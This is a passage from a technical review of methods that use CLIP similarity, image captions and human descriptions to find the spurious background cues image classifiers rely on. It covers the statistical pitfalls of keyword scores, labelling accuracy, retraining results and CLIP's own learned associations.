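An auditor who used only ClipCap would have had no score for "boat" or "ocean", and one who used any one of the other four captioners would have had none for "lake". All five produced "beach", which revealed the broad cue, so the choice of captioner mostly affects which more specific words turn up. Kim and colleagues suggest combining several captioners, which would take little time, since the slowest of the five, LLaVA, needed 1.9 seconds per image.

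Their own lists for landbirds also differ. "Seagull" ranks first in the comparison of ERM with Group DRO, with a score of 3.10, but is missing from the complete list, where "ocean" ranks first with 3.41. The complete list also contains "boat", so it probably did not come from ClipCap. But a different captioner cannot explain why words in both lists have slightly different scores, because a word's score does not depend on the captions.

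"Seagull" is a strange keyword for landbirds because gulls are waterbirds. The captioner probably mislabeled landbirds on beaches as gulls, just as the classifier mislabels them as waterbirds. The keyword is still useful for identifying beach backgrounds, even though it is wrong about the birds.

The captions of misclassified images can reveal a cue common among the correct images only if some of the misclassified images show it too. This happened with ImageNet's stethoscopes, where "doctor" scored −0.81 and "medical" −0.99. The classifier recognised 88% of the stethoscopes captioned with either word, compared with 69.1% of all stethoscopes. A cue that is rarer among the errors, such as the chest tube, would probably not be extracted as a keyword. Extracting keywords from the captions of correct images as well would remedy this with almost no extra work, since Kim and colleagues already caption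 those images to calculate subgroup accuracies.

The approach fails when the captioner describes the images poorly. When Kim and colleagues tried it, ClipCap produced captions such as "broken nose" for chest X-rays and "city from the air" for satellite images. The X-ray caption is nonsense, and the satellite caption is true of so many satellite images that it can't separate errors from correct predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that such fields need a specialised captioner.

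For X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues instead searched radiologists' reports from a different collection than the X-rays they were studying. The reports worked better than descriptions from two models made for chest X-rays. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also used doctors' reports to build their list of X-ray phrases. In a specialised field, text experts have already written may therefore be a better source than new captions.

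### Hypotheses from a language model

A keyword cannot express a relation between things. Ghosh and colleagues made a set of images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the other had the same boxes in random places, so the keywords "yellow", "red" and "box" fit both classes equally well. From the captions, the language model in LADDER generated the correct hypothesis that the classifier relied on the position of the boxes. Such a hypothesis is harder to score with CLIP than to generate, because one or two words can account for most of a long phrase's similarity score.

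A language model can also use records that are not available to a captioner. Ghosh and colleagues gave one the metadata for a set of mammograms, and it proposed the patient's age as a possible bias. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. The ages came from the metadata, so this check did not depend on an image-text model.

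Some methods ask a language model for candidate words without showing it any captions. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) does this to replace the list that a DrML user has to write by hand. Ghosh and colleagues criticise a similar method, HiBug, for producing superficial keywords because the language model has no text from the dataset. For example, a language model asked about boats will surely suggest water, but it is much less likely to suggest a photographer's signature in the corner, which a caption might mention.

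Better captions seem to help LADDER only a little. On Waterbirds, the classifiers it repaired had worst-group accuracies of 91.4% with captions from BLIP, 91.6% with BLIP-2, 91.8% with ClipCap and 93.1% with GPT-4o. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 87.4% with ClipCap to 90.3% with GPT-4o. Both datasets are an easy test of captions, since each has one broad cue that even a weak captioner can describe. Newer captioners might make more difference where the cue is rare or small. ConceptScope, from 2025, needs no candidate words.

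### Descriptions by people

In Clarify, a system by Lee and colleagues, users write the phrases to be tested. The system shows the images of one class in two groups, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user completes a sentence about what the AI often gets wrong, and the system uses CLIP to show how well the phrase separates the two groups. The user can then try another phrase.

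In a study with 26 non-experts, the task took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. For Waterbirds, many of them typed "forest" or "trees", but others typed "eyes", "wings" or "been generated by ai". When Lee and colleagues retrained the classifier with each person's best phrase, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% and reached 82.5% for the best participant, compared with 75.7% for a phrase from one of the researchers. People can also notice problems that a dataset's users have overlooked. In CelebA, participants found that the classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people, in addition to the known problem with blond men.

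For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves. They excluded classes with very high or very low accuracy, then chose the 100 remaining classes for which automatic keywords separated errors best. They wrote a description for 31 of these, such as "car" for sliding doors, which the classifier recognised in buildings but not on vehicles. They then ran Kim and colleagues' method on classes for which they had written a description and compared the results.

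The top automatic keywords often nearly restated the class. For the bighorn, a wild sheep, they were "goat" (1.39) and "sheep" (1.35), whereas the human description was "rocky hillside". Other keywords came from very few captions. "Street lamp" had the top score for spotlights (3.32) but appeared in only one image's caption. The human description was among the ten best automatic keywords for only 5 of the 31 classes.

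Lee and colleagues also used each description to divide a class into images that fit it and images that do not, then measured accuracy on the harder group. That accuracy averaged 21.1% for the human descriptions and 45.2% for the top automatic keywords, so the human descriptions isolated much harder groups. Retraining with the human descriptions raised accuracy from 21.1% to 28.7%, while retraining with the automatic keywords changed it from 45.2% to 44.3%.

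People did better, but the researchers were comparing their own system with a rival, and some features of the test helped their side. They included only classes for which they had found a description, so the test left out any class where people had failed. While writing the descriptions, they saw ten automatically generated keywords for each class. They could also revise a description until it separated the errors well on the same validation images they later used to measure accuracy. This last advantage can't explain the whole result, because the hard groups remained hard on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test images.

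The automatic method was also at a disadvantage because each class has only 50 validation images. With a standard deviation of 3.5, as before, and an accuracy between 20% and 80%, a CLIP score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2, so the score of 1.39 for "goat" is hardly distinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues used the ImageNet training set, which has about 1,280 images per class, and there the standard error can be as low as 0.2. The people had at most the same 50 validation images, but they could use what they already knew about sheep and hillsides.

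The criticisms of individual keywords are only partly fair. "Goat" identifies a difficult group, since the classifier recognised just one of the 17 bighorns with that word in their captions. The captioner and the classifier may have confused the same animals with goats. That is useful to know about the classifier, but "goat" is not a background cue. Some of the human descriptions have the same weakness, since "tea cup" for cups, "black minivan" for minivans and "shaggy dog" for briards all name the object or a variety of it.

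"Street lamp" became a candidate because it appeared in the caption of a single image, so its reported subgroup accuracy of 0.0% is worthless. Its CLIP score, however, compares the phrase with every spotlight image. "Street", "city" and "night" also scored above 1, so the classifier may well have had trouble with lamps in streets at night. Lee and colleagues list 60 keywords across six classes, and 26 of them appear in the captions of three images or fewer. The scores for those 26 may still be meaningful, but their subgroup accuracies can't confirm it.

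The loupe class shows another reason the method can miss what people see. The human description was "person holding a magnifying glass". "Magnifying glass" was among the automatic keywords, but it came last, with a score of −6.19, because the method ranks words by their association with errors and this one is associated with correct predictions. Its score has the largest absolute value in the six lists, so ranking by absolute value would have put it first.

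Lee and colleagues think automatic keywords can still give people a starting point and help them decide which parts of a large dataset to look at first, which is how they used the keywords on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues also intend their method to assist people, who make the final judgment. The test supports using keywords to assist people better than it supports replacing the keywords with people.

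### Many words and few errors

The highest score expected by chance grows with the number of candidate words. The next table extends the earlier estimate for 20 words to other lists and numbers of errors, again assuming a standard deviation of 3.5 and independent scores.

| Candidate words | 94 errors among 933 images | 25 errors among 50 images | 10 errors among 933 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
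| 20 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The first column matches the landbirds, where "ocean" at 3.41 would stand out even from a list of 10,000 words. The second column resembles an ImageNet class in Clarify's test. There, the same score would stand out for one of 20 keywords but not for the best of 10,000. With only ten errors, the top score from a long list would be expected to exceed 4 from noise alone. These figures are somewhat too high because related words have correlated scores. For the same reason, several related words near the top are weaker confirmation than they seem. If the misclassified images happen to include a few harbours, "boat", "dock" and "ship" will all score well.

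A short list is safer only if its author did not choose it by looking at the scores. Someone who tries 30 phrases in Clarify and keeps the best has tested 30 candidates, even if only one goes into the report. Before considering any words, Jain and colleagues check how well their linear classifier predicts errors on images it was not trained on. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no consistent pattern in the errors, and the top caption probably means little.

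The permutation test described earlier can account for the number of words tested, but only if each shuffle repeats the whole search. With a fixed list, that means scoring every word again and recording the highest score. With caption keywords, it also means extracting new keywords from the images labeled as errors in that shuffle, because the original keywords came from the real errors. The captions and embeddings can be reused. Extracting keywords took Kim and colleagues 5 seconds on CelebA, so a thousand repetitions would take about an hour and a half.

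## Deciding whether a single image shows the cue

A CLIP score compares two sets of images but doesn't identify which images show a forest. Measuring a classifier's accuracy on forest images, or retraining it to rely less on forests, requires knowing whether each image shows one. Similarity is less reliable for a single image than for a set of a hundred, where random variation averages out.

### From a similarity to a label

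Kim and colleagues give each image the label of the prompt it most resembles. They write some prompts for land backgrounds, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and others for water backgrounds, using keywords with CLIP scores above 1.0. For CelebA, they compare each image with prompts containing "man" or "male" and with the same prompts without those words.

With one prompt $w$ for water and one prompt $l$ for land, the rule is to label image $I$ "water" if

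$$(t_w-t_l)\cdot v_I \approx (b_w-b_l)+f(I,w)-f(I,l) > 0,$$

where the right-hand side uses the earlier split of a similarity into four parts. The general level of the scoring model cancels, and so does the image's own offset. The difference between the offsets of the two phrases remains. This is the reverse of the CLIP score, where the phrase's offset cancels and the image offsets may not.

That leftover can make labels wrong. Suppose a gull over the sea has a similarity of 0.27 to the ocean prompt and 0.24 to the forest prompt, while a gull in bamboo has 0.25 and 0.24. The nearest-prompt rule labels both images "ocean", although only the first shows the sea. The differences are 0.03 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 would separate the images, but the rule always uses a threshold of zero. Kim and colleagues combine many templates, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

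The rule also labels every image as land or water, even one of a bird against a plain sky. This hardly matters in Waterbirds, where every background is one or the other. For ordinary photographs, a threshold on the similarity to a single phrase is more natural, because it allows for images that don't show a forest, for example.

Lee and colleagues use such a threshold in Clarify. The user can set it after looking at sample images, or the program can choose the value that best separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions. Let $r_W(\tau)$ be the share of a class's misclassified images with a similarity above the threshold $\tau$, and $r_C(\tau)$ the same share for the correctly classified ones. If one predicts an error whenever the similarity is above $\tau$, the balanced accuracy is the average of $r_W(\tau)$ and $1-r_C(\tau)$. Clarify's Error Score rescales the best value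 so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1:

$$\text{Error Score}=2\left(\max_{\tau}\frac{r_W(\tau)+1-r_C(\tau)}{2}-0.5\right)=\max_{\tau}\,[\,r_W(\tau)-r_C(\tau)\,].$$

For example, CLIP might score 5 misclassified and 10 correctly classified waterbird images against the phrase "forest". If four of the misclassified images and one of the correctly classified images score above a threshold of 0.23, the balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. If no other threshold gives a higher balanced accuracy, the Error Score is 2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.70. This equals the difference between the fractions of each group above the threshold, 0.8 − 0.1.

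The second form of the formula resembles $q_W-q_C$, the first factor of the CLIP score, but leaves out the second factor, the strength of CLIP's response to the word. This makes the Error Score better suited to comparing words.

The Error Score's weakness is that it takes the maximum over thresholds. A threshold above every image always gives 0, so the score can't be negative and chance can only raise it. For a class with 25 errors and 25 correct predictions, a phrase unrelated to the errors would score 0.16 on average. The best of 20 such phrases would score about 0.35 if their similarities were independent. An ImageNet class has only 50 validation images, so a moderate Error Score there is weak evidence.

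The automatic threshold is also the one that best separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions, so it may not separate images with forests from those without. In the example, the classifier is right on one of the five "forest" images and on nine of the ten others. Part of this gap comes from choosing the threshold to separate the errors in these same images, so a fair estimate requires new ones.

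LADDER, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, converts a similarity $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and labels the attribute as present if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when $s$ is positive. Ordinary CLIP similarities are nearly always positive, so this rule would almost always label the attribute as present. LADDER presumably centres or rescales the scores first, though the description of the labelling step doesn't include this.

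### Agreement with the true backgrounds

The background of each Waterbirds image is known, so the similarity-based labels can be checked against it. This is the most direct test of whether similarity detects water, because the correct answers don't depend on the classifier's errors.

Kim and colleagues compared their labels with three other methods for picking out waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. JTT ("Just Train Twice") uses the confidence of an ordinary classifier, Domino uses its clusters (here two per class), and the method of Jain, Lawrence and colleagues uses its linear classifiers. Kim and colleagues plot the trade-off between hits and false alarms that AUROC summarises, and describe their labels as near-optimal and far ahead of the others. They report the same for blond men in CelebA.

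The comparison favoured the keyword method, which already had the names of the backgrounds, sorted into land and water. The other three methods had to infer the rare group from the classifier's behaviour, so they had little evidence for identifying a waterbird on land when the classifier got it right. The result is good evidence that CLIP can tell a lake from a forest when someone supplies the words, but it doesn't show that keywords are the best way to discover an unknown cue.

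AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, so it can't show whether the threshold is in the right place. In the two-gull example, AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though one of the two labels is wrong.

Agreement on balanced images is also a poor guide to the purity of the groups used for retraining, because some of those groups are rare in the training data. Suppose a labeller is right for 95% of the images on each background. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, so the labeller's "land" group would contain about 126 of the first and 7 of the second. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, so the "land" group would contain about 53 of each, and half of it would be wrong.

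In their 2025 work on ConceptScope, Choi and Lim tested how well single features of their CLIP-based autoencoder detect the four kinds of scene in Waterbirds. For comparison, they took captions from two models and asked a language model whether each caption implied the scene. Precision is the share of images marked as showing a scene that do show it, and recall is the share of images with the scene that the method finds. F1 combines the two.

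| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-NeXT captions | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Features from CLIP | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

CLIP's representations contain a lot of information about the background, but labels for individual images are still wrong fairly often. About one in five images marked as showing a given scene show something else, and the features miss nearly a quarter of the images that do show it. This task is harder than separating water from land, because mistaking a lake for an ocean counts as an error. But Choi and Lim chose the best feature for each scene using images with known backgrounds, which an auditor looking for an unknown cue doesn't have.

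These features also differ from similarities to a word. On Waterbirds, the two had a correlation of 0.74 and a rank correlation of 0.91. But Choi and Lim sorted the images by feature strength, divided them into 100 groups and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between images, so the agreement for a single image is probably lower.

The CLIP features had a higher F1 for objects (0.83) and facial attributes (0.81) than for textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55), so a label for "boat" is likely to be more trustworthy than one for "rough surface".

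The caption results also affect the caption-based subgroup accuracies of Kim and colleagues. They used a different captioner by default, but if it behaves like these two, a mention is fairly good evidence and silence is very weak evidence. Captions probably mention the ocean most often when a lot of it is visible. The accuracy on those images could then be lower than on ocean images in general. (Both captioners in the test are old by now, and a current one would probably miss fewer backgrounds.)

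### Retraining on the labels

If the labels are good enough, they can replace the true groups in training a classifier that relies less on the background. Kim and colleagues used their labels with Group DRO. Lee and colleagues used a similar objective, which splits a class's training images at the threshold and minimises the larger of the two average losses. They retrained only the last layer, on a frozen CLIP image encoder.

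Ghosh and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, but they did so once for each proposed attribute, using held-out images balanced for that attribute. For a new image, their method, LADDER, uses the version of the layer whose attribute best fits the image.

These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The last column is for Group DRO with the true backgrounds.

| Source of the labels | Ordinary training (%) | Labels from words (%) | True labels (%) |
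|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from captions | 62.6 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| LADDER | 69.1 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| Clarify, average of 26 non-experts | 63.4 | 69.8 | 81.3 |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 63.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks and training methods differ. In the first row, the keyword labels did slightly better than the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the true labels may contain noise. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the difference is 0.8 points and the result for the true labels has a margin of ±1.3.

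The average Clarify participant gained much less, 6.4 points, and results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If the gains were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of participants ended up below ordinary training. The average is also somewhat inflated, because it counts each person's most successful phrase, chosen after retraining. Accuracy over all images fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. Clarify did much better on CelebA, where the average participant raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 83.7%.

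The choice of encoder also matters. With a larger CLIP encoder, ordinary training already reached 79.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and a description written by one of the researchers raised this only to 81.8%. True labels gave 88.5%, so the description left room for improvement.

Kim and colleagues also tested their method on natural photographs from MetaShift, where cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors. It found the keywords "street" for cats and "room" for dogs. In the mildest version of the two-class task, where the unusual combinations had a weight of 12%, worst-group accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 74.5% with keyword labels and 77.8% with true labels. In the most extreme version, with a weight of 1%, the figures were 37.5%, 51.6% and 52.6%. In both versions, keyword labels brought most of the gain that true labels did. With ten classes, even the true labels added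 less than 4 points.

### What a gain in accuracy proves

A large gain suggests that the labels contain information about the background, but even inaccurate labels can produce one. In the earlier example of a labeller that is right 95% of the time, half of the waterbirds labelled "land" were really on water, but the group included 53 of the 56 waterbirds that were really on land. Giving that group more weight would still counteract the link between waterbirds and water, because half of its images show waterbirds on land.

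A method can also improve worst-group accuracy without describing the cue in words. JTT does this by giving extra weight to the training images that a first classifier gets wrong. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it reached 83.8% on the worst group in Waterbirds, which is about three quarters of the way from 62.6% to 90.7%.

The choice of training settings may also have helped. Kim and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings, then chose the combination and the stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images. If they calculated that accuracy from the true backgrounds, they still used some of the information that the keywords were meant to replace.

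On Waterbirds, LADDER retrains the last layer on images from the balanced validation set. Even a random selection of those images would have nearly balanced backgrounds, so retraining on it could reduce the shortcut even if the attribute labels were worthless. The improvement on CelebA, from 62.2% to 88.9%, is better evidence for the labels, because blond men are rare in its validation images as well as its training images.

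Kim and colleagues tested the effect of adding a meaningless word, "face", on CelebA, where every image shows a face. They retrained the classifier with groups based on "man" and then with groups based on both "man" and "face". Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with "man" alone and 90.0% with both, a difference well within the margin of error. Their explanation is that a meaningless word picks out something like a random subset of the images. Such a subset has about the same average loss as the rest, so Group DRO doesn't give it extra weight while the "man" group is doing worse.

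This means that a few bad keywords may not get in the way of training a better classifier, but an improvement doesn't show that the original classifier had learned every cue the keywords name. An auditor who saw only the 90.0% might conclude that the classifier had a problem with faces. Retraining with each keyword separately would help. If Kim and colleagues are right about random subsets, using "face" alone should bring little or no improvement over ordinary training with the same settings.

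Even a word that works alone may not describe what the errors have in common. All the participants in the Clarify study described the same class of birds, but the phrases that produced their best classifiers included both "forest" and "water". The training method treats the two sides of a split alike, so "forest" and "water" can divide the images into nearly the same two groups. "Seagulls", the best phrase for two participants, may also have worked by matching images of the sea.

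## Associations that come from CLIP itself

CLIP's training may explain why "seagulls" can pick out images of the sea. CLIP was trained on captioned photographs, and photographs of gulls or boats usually show water too. The training compares each caption with the whole image, so it does not separate the boat from whatever tends to surround it. A picture of open sea may therefore match "boat" fairly well even with no boat in it. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for class names. A caption such as "a photo of a landbird" does not mention the trees behind the bird, so CLIP can learn to align the phrase with the trees.

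A high score for "boat" has two possible explanations. Boats may be more common among the audited classifier's errors, or only water may be more common there, and CLIP gives images containing water a higher similarity to "boat".

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Some of these errors are harmless. In the earlier example of 933 landbirds, water appears in 95% of the 98 misclassified images and 45% of the 835 correctly classified ones. Suppose an image without boats or water has a similarity of 20 points to "boat" (a cosine similarity of 0.20). The table gives the mean similarity to "boat" in four cases, and no image in the first three shows a boat.

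| What raises the similarity to "boat" | Misclassified | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| An error of 2 points on every image | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| An error of 2 points on images of water | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| Real boats in a fifth of the water scenes, worth 10 points each | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.0 |

The subtraction removes any error that is equal in both sets, just as it removes a phrase's offset, but it leaves errors that vary with the background, because the sets differ in background. The resulting score of 1.0 is well above its standard error of 0.37, so more images would only make the auditor more confident in it.

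In symbols, let a boat raise the similarity to "boat" by $\beta$ and water raise it by $\gamma$. If $b_W$ and $b_C$ are the shares of misclassified and correct images that show a boat, and $q_W$ and $q_C$ the shares that show water, then

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{boat})=\beta\,(b_W-b_C)+\gamma\,(q_W-q_C).$$

The simplified model used earlier for "water" had only one such term. Here there are two, and the average similarities cannot separate them, but the similarities of individual images might. Real boats would give a few images much higher similarities than the rest, whereas the error on water would shift all the water scenes a little. Looking at the ten images that match "boat" best would often show whether real boats are responsible.

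In this example the mistake is fairly mild, since "boat" at least points to the right kind of background. The mistake is worse if the classifier's errors come from the object. Suppose a boat classifier makes more errors on boats under tarpaulins, and water is equally common in its correct and misclassified images. Suppose also that a boat in full view raises CLIP's similarity to "water" by 2 points, and that 90% of the correct images but only 50% of the misclassified ones show a boat in full view. "Water" then gets a reversed CLIP score of 0.8, and the auditor would suspect a background cue although the backgrounds do not differ.

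In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds misclassified as waterbirds may look more like gulls than other landbirds do, and a gull-like bird may raise an image's CLIP similarity to "ocean" on any background.

### Words for things that are not there

Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, tested CLIP on altered COCO photographs. They chose images with at least two kinds of object, removed every object of one kind, and used an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background. They skipped images where the gap would have covered more than 70% of the picture. They then had CLIP choose the best caption for each altered image from a large collection of human-written captions.

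When a frisbee was erased from a picture of dogs, CLIP's best match was a caption about two dogs sharing a frisbee in the snow. When food was erased from a picture of a dog, the best match was a caption about eating food from a plate. Kim, Koepke and colleagues counted a caption as correct if it mentioned the remaining objects and not the erased one. CLIP's top-ranked caption was correct for 58.6% of the altered COCO images.

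The other 41.4% may include captions that failed because they left out something still in the picture, as well as captions that named phantom objects. In a long caption, "dogs" and "snow" may also account for most of the match, so that a wrong "frisbee" lowers the score only slightly. The experiment shows that naming an absent object has little effect on CLIP's score. It does not show that "frisbee" alone would match the picture.

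*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares CLIP's scores for a single concept on images of a class that show the concept and images of the same class that do not. The two sets of scores were almost identical on a collection of monuments and on CUB, the bird photographs that supplied the birds in Waterbirds. The images without the concept scored higher in 40–50% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) give the example of photographs that show only a cat's face. CLIP's score for "tail" goes up on these photographs because CLIP's similarities to "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together.

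If CLIP matches every image of a cat to "tail" equally well, the excess similarity is the same for misclassified and correctly classified cats, so it cancels. But a visible tail then adds almost nothing to the similarity, so the score for "tail" would not reveal a classifier that relied on tails. An association with the class therefore tends to hide cues, while an association with the background tends to create false ones. Hidden cues are probably less of a problem for backgrounds than for tails, because a forest fills much more of the image. On Waterbirds, Choi and Lim could detect the kind of scene reasonably well from CLIP's representations.

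### A bag of concepts

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant and had it choose the lemon's colour, and it chose purple. For a systematic test, they put photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, in 494 combinations, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time when the picture contained a single object. With two objects, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time.

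Yamada and colleagues explain the near-total reversal by treating the image and the text as two unordered bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for both the lemon and yellow, because yellow goes with lemons. That leaves the eggplant, which "purple" partly covers because purple goes with eggplants. So "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon". They call this concept association bias. A model that had only lost track of which colour belonged to which object would choose between the two colours at random, rather than nearly always choosing the wrong one.

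One test broke the link between object and colour by using generated images of fruit in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. The reversal, in which CLIP favours the other object's colour, depends on an association that CLIP has already learned.

The bias persists in later models. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger OpenCLIP model and simpler prompts. The model chose the right colour in 11.2% of cases and the other object's colour in 86.7%. With unnatural colours, it was right 61.9% of the time. They found milder forms of the same error for material, shape, size and temperature.

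In an audit, a score for "yellow bird" does not show whether the bird or the background is yellow, because the phrase can match a brown bird in front of yellow bamboo. The lemon example applies less directly to "boat", because the picture with the lemon does contain purple, whereas the picture of the sea does not contain a boat. Still, if "purple" can partly stand for an eggplant, "boat" can partly stand for a harbour in the same way.

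Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, trace such confusion to CLIP's poor ability to locate objects. They had models label every position in an image and measured how much the labels overlapped with regions that people had marked, where 100% is perfect. A CLIP model they trained reached 17.5%. Changing the image encoder's initial weights and how it combines the positions into one embedding raised the overlap to 50.8% with the same training captions. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (46.0% before, 45.3% after). A model can evidently name objects well with little information about which part of the image the name refers to.

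### Animals away from their usual background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence that backgrounds affect how well CLIP matches an image with a word, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. To build their dataset, CounterAnimal, they collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then used CLIP to choose each animal's name from the 1,000 class names in ImageNet. For 45 kinds of animal, they kept the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst.

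| Animal | Usual background | Accuracy (%) | Unusual background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6 | grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | water | 93.6 | earth | 68.9 |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7 | sky | 55.5 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8 | tree | 41.8 |

The swan appears in both sets of photographs, so something about the water photographs makes "black swan" score highest of the 1,000 names more often. If water has this effect for swans, it very likely has it for boats too.

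The figures in the table are somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using the same model's accuracy, so chance differences in that accuracy widened the gaps. Averaged over the dataset, that model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points from the usual backgrounds to the unusual ones. OpenAI's model of the same size, which was not used to choose the backgrounds, had a smaller but still large drop of 23.5 points. The unusual photographs might also be harder for any model, but classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on them than CLIP models did, which suggests that much of the drop is specific to CLIP.

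### Searching for unexpected associations

CounterAnimal tests a kind of association that its makers had in mind. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP for ones that nobody had proposed. They trained a sparse autoencoder, like the one in ConceptScope, to split CLIP's image representation into thousands of components. For a given image and class name, they estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity $y$ by

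$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$. This approximates how far the similarity would fall if one switched the component off. They then looked at images that matched a class name well but did not belong to the class, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class.

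Dreyer and colleagues reviewed the flagged components by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Of these, 76 came from words with several meanings (a crane is a bird and a machine), 78 from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 from writing in the image and 57 from spurious correlations. The counts depend on the threshold and on the 1,000 ImageNet names they tested, so they can't be used to predict how often a given word will fail. But they show that co-occurrence is only one way CLIP can match the wrong image. "Kite", one of the candidate words for landbirds, is both a toy and a bird of prey, which makes its score of 0.67 even harder to interpret.

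Rewording the text prompt helps with some of these failures. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well CLIP similarity separates real members of a class from the misleading images. Using a template and a longer description together raised the AUROC by 0.15 for words with several meanings and by 0.12 for writing in the image. For spurious correlations, the AUROC changed by −0.005, with a standard error of 0.012. Averaging over templates, the usual remedy for sensitivity to wording, is therefore unlikely to stop CLIP from matching "boat" to the sea.

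They also found that classifying with class names was less prone to spurious correlations than using linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. A method that learns a direction from images may therefore pick up more accidental features than one that scores words, although the word scores still reflect CLIP's own associations.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, automate the search without opening up the model. SPELUNKA takes a set of images, such as photographs of people, and has one model caption them and another extract the things that the captions mention. It then ranks the images by their similarity to a query such as "person" and compares how often each thing appears among the best matches and in the whole set:

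$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

In a collection of faces, smiling was 12.3 percentage points more common among the images that AIMv2, a model similar to CLIP, scored as the best matches for "person" than in the collection as a whole. Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. The associations therefore seem to come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

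Two of their other results are weaker. On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest", but this only shows that the captions often mention the backgrounds. They also report that the words it finds predict which images will be among the best matches, with an average AUROC of 0.93 for 16 words. But the predictor uses each image's similarity to those words, computed with the same CLIP model that ranks the images, so the result shows that CLIP's similarities to related words are correlated, which could be true even if the images did not show what the words name.

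Parent and colleagues also prove that a biased captioner does not reverse the direction of an association. If the captioner mentions a boat in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have one and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the measured difference is on average $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. (This $\beta$ is different from the one above.) The proof assumes that both rates are the same among the best matches as in the whole set, which is again the harmless case of an error equal in both sets. Suppose instead that no image has a boat, that the captioner mentions one in 10% of the water scenes and none of the land scenes, and that 90% of the best matches but only half of all images show water. "Boat" would then appear in 9% of the captions for the best matches and 5% of all captions, a difference of 4 points, although the true difference is zero.

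The same reasoning applies to Kim and colleagues' keywords, which also come from captions. A captioner that has learned to associate boats with water may include "boat" in a caption because the image shows water, and CLIP may then give that keyword a high similarity score because it has learned the same association.

SPELUNKA suggests a simple check on a suspicious word. An auditor can find images without boats, some of water and some of land, and compute CLIP's mean similarity to "boat" for each group. The difference between the means estimates $\gamma$. Multiplying it by $q_W-q_C$ gives the part of the score that the association explains. In the example, this would be 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, the entire score. With 50 images in each group and a standard deviation of 3.5, the standard error of $\gamma$ would be 0.7, which is precise enough to flag a possible problem but not to correct the score exactly.

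### Whether a better scoring model helps

All these tests are of particular models, and the results may differ for larger or newer ones. On CounterAnimal, larger models seem to depend less on background when measured by the drop in accuracy, but not when measured by the relative increase in errors. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web images with captions, the error rate of a medium-sized model (ViT-B/16) rose from 26.8% on usual backgrounds to 46.8% on unusual ones, an increase of 20.0 points, or a factor of 1.7. The largest model's error rate rose from 12.4% to 23.0%, an increase of 10.6 points, or a factor of 1.9.

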